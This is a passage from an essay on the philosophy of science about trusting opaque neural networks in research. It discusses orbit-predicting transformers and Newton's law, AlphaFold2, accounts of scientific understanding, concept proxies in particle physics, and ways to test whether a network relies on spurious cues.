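Scientists can avoid much of this problem by treating the model's output as an idea to test rather than a finding. Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that opacity causes trouble chiefly when people treat outputs as claims that need justification, such as candidate scientific knowledge or the basis for a high-stakes decision. Philosophers call this the "context of justification" and distinguish it from the "context of discovery", where scientists come up with ideas to test. Good ideas can come from dreams or lucky accidents, so they can also come from a network that nobody understands.

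Suppose a chemist has 10,000 molecules, of which 100 would work against a disease, and can test only 200. If she chose at random, she would find about two that work. If she instead tests the 200 that a neural network ranks highest, and one in ten works, she finds 20. Her evidence that these 20 work comes entirely from her laboratory tests, so it doesn't matter whether the network ranked them by their chemistry or by the style of the chemist who designed them.

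It does matter for the 80 working molecules that she never tested. If the network follows chemists' styles, those 80 may include all the unusual ones, and she can't find that out by testing only the top of the list. She could learn something about what she is missing by spending part of her budget on molecules chosen at random. The program in the simulated search by Zhang's team had the same problem.

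The check also has to be independent of whatever misled the model. More than a dozen studies used the faulty counts of microbes in tumours, so their agreement with the original study was weak evidence that it was right. Duede's argument is convincing when an independent check is possible, and Beisbart calls the usefulness of networks for discovery uncontroversial. But the argument doesn't help a doctor who has to act on a prediction before anyone can check it.

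### Predicting beyond known conditions

When scientists want to predict something outside the range of their data, they have no test set for it. They need some other reason to expect the pattern to continue, and the best reason is a law of nature. Newton's law of gravitation applies to comets, moons and spacecraft as well as to the planets whose movements first suggested it. Johannes Kepler had already predicted the planets' positions very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses, but his method did not explain why the orbits were ellipses, and it applied only to orbits.

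Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. Its R² on solar systems it had not seen was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

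They then gave the network 100 small new tasks, each with an artificial dataset in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' state. The state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the motion in Newton's theory. A network that organises orbits by state should, after a little training on such a task, give similar answers for similar states. This network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

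A more specific test concerned the force between a planet and its sun, which in Newton's theory is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, applied it to five random samples of further systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers in each sample. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

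F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

This formula doesn't contain the distance. The inner cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the outer cosine lies between 0.54 and 1, and the force could never double. Under Newton's law, halving the distance makes the force four times as strong. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

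A program that searches for a formula will return one even if the network's answers follow no simple rule, and that formula will probably be odd and change from sample to sample. The five formulas therefore don't show that the network has learned five theories. Vafa and colleagues accordingly describe it as behaving "as if" it constructs different laws.

Their experiments with the board game Othello give a better idea of what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. The researchers then trained one network further to reconstruct the board from the moves. Many of its boards were wrong, but even these often allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The original training had rewarded correct next moves, and the network had learned enough about the board to make them.

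The orbit experiment leaves open whether a transformer can learn about forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa's team had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, random at first, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

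They then varied how many past positions the network could see. A body that was at 10 and is now at 12 will next be at 14 if no force acts on it. A force changes this by an amount that depends on the acceleration a and the time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + a · Δt²

A network can therefore predict the next position from two earlier ones, but only if it can compute the acceleration, and hence the force. With a hundred positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

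Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to look for both kinds of quantity in the networks' activations. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a known quantity from the activations. The table shows the approximate R² values.

| Past positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long view was closer to Kepler, and the one with the short view was closer to Newton. The long view gave more accurate predictions, so a team choosing by accuracy would pick the network that represents the force less well.

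Rearranging the equation above makes the result for two positions less surprising. The acceleration is a sum of multiples of three positions, so a linear probe could assemble the direction of the force from positions alone, though not its strength. Vafa's team had also warned that a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not repeat the tests with new tasks, so we don't know whether their short-view network would pass those tests. They speculate that a network with the right mechanism would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

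The two studies show that networks can predict almost perfectly while working very differently inside. They also show that the network with a hundred positions had learned something real, unlike a cue such as a hospital's letter, since planets do move in ellipses. But an ellipse would still mislead anyone who used it to predict the path of a planet with two suns or a spacecraft that fires its engine.

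In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, the philosopher Kieval argues that scientists can have some reason to trust a network's internal workings without being able to interpret them, if they built relevant theory into its design. His example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers adapted it so that its estimated distances between amino acids should obey the triangle inequality, which means, for example, that if A is 4 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A can be at most 9 units from C. Kieval thinks a standard network without such constraints gives scientists much weaker grounds for trust.

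This is sensible advice, but some constraints protect better than others. The triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, so enforcing it rules out impossible shapes but does not stop a network from copying the shape of a similar protein in its training data. Limiting a network to two past positions is a stronger constraint because it removes the information needed for the alternative strategy. The researchers could choose that limit because they already knew the form of Newton's theory.

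### Learning why something happens

Suppose a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart asks what else would have to be true before a scientist could claim to understand, from the network, why the storm occurred. He combines several philosophers' accounts of understanding into five conditions:

1. The scientist has an explanation, for example one that names a cause, a mechanism or a law of nature, without irrelevant detail.
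2. The explanation is correct, at least in its main points.
3. The scientist accepts it.
4. The scientist can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different weather.
5. The scientist has good grounds for accepting it.

The first condition already raises a problem. We can write the network's prediction as an argument: yesterday's temperatures and pressures were such and such, today's depend on yesterday's in the way the network calculates, and so there will be a storm. The middle step neither states a known law nor names a cause. It might break down into steps that do, but nobody can tell without knowing more about the network. A traditional weather simulation may be just as hard to follow in detail, but its programmers know it contains an explanation because they put the equations of fluid motion into it.

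Beisbart considers weaker ways of meeting the conditions. A scientist could believe that the network contains the right explanation without knowing what it is, much as I can trust that Berta knows where the party is when I don't. A scientist could also vary the inputs and see how the forecast changes. Beisbart grants that scientists can learn about connections in the weather this way, but he denies that this explains the storm, because they still have no explanation to reason with.

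Emily Sullivan is more optimistic. In a 2022 paper, she argues that the main obstacle to understanding is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. One of her examples is Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from electronic health records. If independent research shows that the factors it uses are connected with a disease, doctors can learn from the model, however complicated its calculations are.

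Sullivan is right that evidence from outside the model matters more than a view of its weights, and such evidence revealed most of the cues in this field. But the chest drain is a problem for her account. Plenty of evidence links drains to collapsed lungs, so a model that relies on them tracks a real connection. It still doesn't explain why a lung collapsed, because the drain is inserted afterwards. Beisbart makes the general point that strong evidence for a correlation leaves open whether the model contains an explanation. Finding out that the model relies on the drain also requires making it a little less opaque.

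In later work, Sullivan compares networks with the highly simplified "toy" models that scientists often use. Duede (2023) takes a similar view in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. Physicists can model a flowing liquid as particles hopping on a grid and get the overall flow right, but this does not show that real liquids are made of grids. Similarly, Duede warns that although a network's inputs and outputs stand for real things, there is no general reason to think that each of its internal parts does. Kieval objects to the comparison because physicists who use a toy model agree on what each part stands for and reason from those parts, whereas there is no such agreement about a network's weights.

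Scientists can still use a model to help explain a phenomenon. Beisbart describes a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger trained a random forest to predict the Earth's temperature from the factors that add energy to the atmosphere or remove it. The model reproduced the observed warming only when these factors included human influences such as greenhouse gases. This suggests that human influence is at least part of the cause.

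The inference is only safe if nothing else that matters changes along with the input. Human influence on the climate has grown fairly steadily, so a forest that used it as a stand-in for the calendar year would give the same result. Climate scientists couldn't rule this out from the model alone, but they can because they know from physics how greenhouse gases warm the planet.

The same dependence on prior knowledge appears in a network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues trained it on the orbits of real bodies in the solar system, and a search for formulas then found the law inside it. They had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Working out the law of gravitation and the unknown masses was still a real achievement, but Beisbart sums up the method as "explanation in, explanation out".

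If explanations are this hard to get from networks, scientists may stop asking for them. Ratti thinks this is already happening in biology. Molecular biologists traditionally want to know the mechanism of a disease, but the new tools are best at classifying and predicting, so people who want to use them have to value classification and prediction. Ratti adds that every scientific method probably influences its users' goals in this way. Jablonka distinguishes useful prediction from chemical understanding, and a field can make rapid progress on one without noticing that it has slowed down on the other.

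### When the network knows something we don't

A network that nobody understands is risky because it may be following a false cue. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite possibility, in which the network relies on a real regularity that people have no concept for.

Boge's argument starts from the claim that neural networks lack concepts. In one experiment, researchers found units in an image-generating network that were active where it drew trees. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared. The units did the job that the concept "tree" does for a person drawing a park. But other units in such networks produced meaningless marks, such as greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Someone who knows what a bedroom is would not draw smudges in it. Boge concludes that the network had learned which patterns of pixels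 occur together but had no concept of a bed.

He calls such internal stand-ins functional concept proxies. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept, but only within a certain range of tasks. It can be misguided, which causes the Clever Hans problem, or it can be the reason a network succeeds.

For evidence of success, Boge turns to particle physics. Detectors measure quantities such as a particle's momentum across the beam. From these, physicists calculate others that are more informative, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. For two decay products with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, in units where the speed of light is 1,

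m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

If two particles of light with an energy of 50 each fly in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and the mass of the pair is 100. If they fly in the same direction, their momenta add up to 100 and the mass is 0. Neither particle's measurements alone can distinguish these cases, so a network has to combine the measurements of both in the right way.

Baldi and colleagues (2014) trained a deep network to recognise simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson. They gave it basic measurements, quantities that physicists calculate from them, or both. The network did better with the basic measurements alone than with the calculated quantities alone, and combining the two improved its performance only modestly. A network with a single hidden layer and a model built from decision trees behaved quite differently. The deep network had apparently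 learned most of what the physicists' formulas contain from the basic measurements. The contrast was weaker for another kind of hypothetical particle. In a later study, using a technique called planing to remove information about mass reduced a network to guessing, which is more direct evidence that its success depended on that information.

SciNet, a network built by Iten and colleagues, is easier to interpret. It had to compress observations of a swinging pendulum into at most three numbers and predict the pendulum's later position from them. After training, one number matched the strength of the force that pulls the pendulum back, another matched the friction that slows it down, and the third hardly varied. Physicists use the same two constants, which nobody had given to the network.

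Boge then asks what would happen if a network did this with data that people understand poorly. It might form a proxy for something that is hard to recognise, occurs throughout the data and is very useful for prediction. Scientists would have the correct predictions but lack the concept needed to understand them or build their own theory. Physicists have needed strange new concepts before, such as spin and entanglement, and took a long time to arrive at them.

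AlphaFold2 shows how much prediction can improve without a matching improvement in understanding. In an international test in 2020, it predicted about two thirds of the protein structures to within experimental accuracy. A staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding computer game, had written that the earlier AlphaFold improved prediction without directly increasing understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

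None of these cases is an example of the problem, because mass, friction and the pull on a pendulum are all familiar quantities, and Boge doesn't identify any concept inside AlphaFold2 that biologists lack. He acknowledges that people could interpret SciNet's three numbers only because they knew which quantities to compare them with. The cases make it plausible that a network could form a proxy for something unknown, and they show why we might not notice.

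Freiesleben (2023) reviewed the wider evidence in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* and concluded that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that people don't. He found little support for the idea that each concept is represented by a single unit. If concepts are spread over many units, an unfamiliar concept will be even harder to find. Tools that translate a network's activity into English may not help much either, since English has no word for a concept that nobody has.

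### Telling the two situations apart

A network that predicts from tissue slides whether a tumour will respond to a drug might score well on held-out slides, while its heatmaps highlight patches where pathologists see nothing unusual. It could be relying on an artefact of the scanner or on a feature of the tissue that pathologists have never described. The score and the heatmaps would look the same in both cases.

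Testing how fragile a network's predictions are wouldn't show whether they rest on a real pattern. In a famous example, a little carefully designed noise made a network classify a panda as a gibbon, though people could see no difference in the picture. This shows that the network was using something other than what people use, but that feature may still have been useful. Ilyas and colleagues found that features which such noise easily destroys can still predict well on new data. The faint pattern in the tumour slides might therefore be real even if it is fragile.

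Experiments that distinguish between the two explanations are more useful. The laboratory could scan the same slides on a different machine, which would change any trace of the scanner but not the tissue. If the predictions change, the network was probably relying on the scanner. If they don't, the laboratory could cut and stain fresh sections from the same tumours, and then try slides from hospitals where patients are no more likely than elsewhere to respond to the drug. A network that relies on a false cue might pass one of these tests, but it is less likely to pass all of them.

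Even then, the network might be detecting a known property of the tumour, such as its grade, that correlates with the response. To check, the researchers would have to compare tumours of the same grade. If the predictions still held up, they would have good evidence for a regularity in the tissue but would not know what it was. To find out, they would need to examine the highlighted patches by other means, such as measuring which proteins the cells contain, and then alter the suspected feature in living cells to see whether the response to the drug changes.

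The Princeton chemists completed a search of this kind when their model led them to one carbon atom in the additives. They had a great advantage because their model's inputs were chemical properties they had chosen and named themselves, whereas the pathologists would have to start from pixels.
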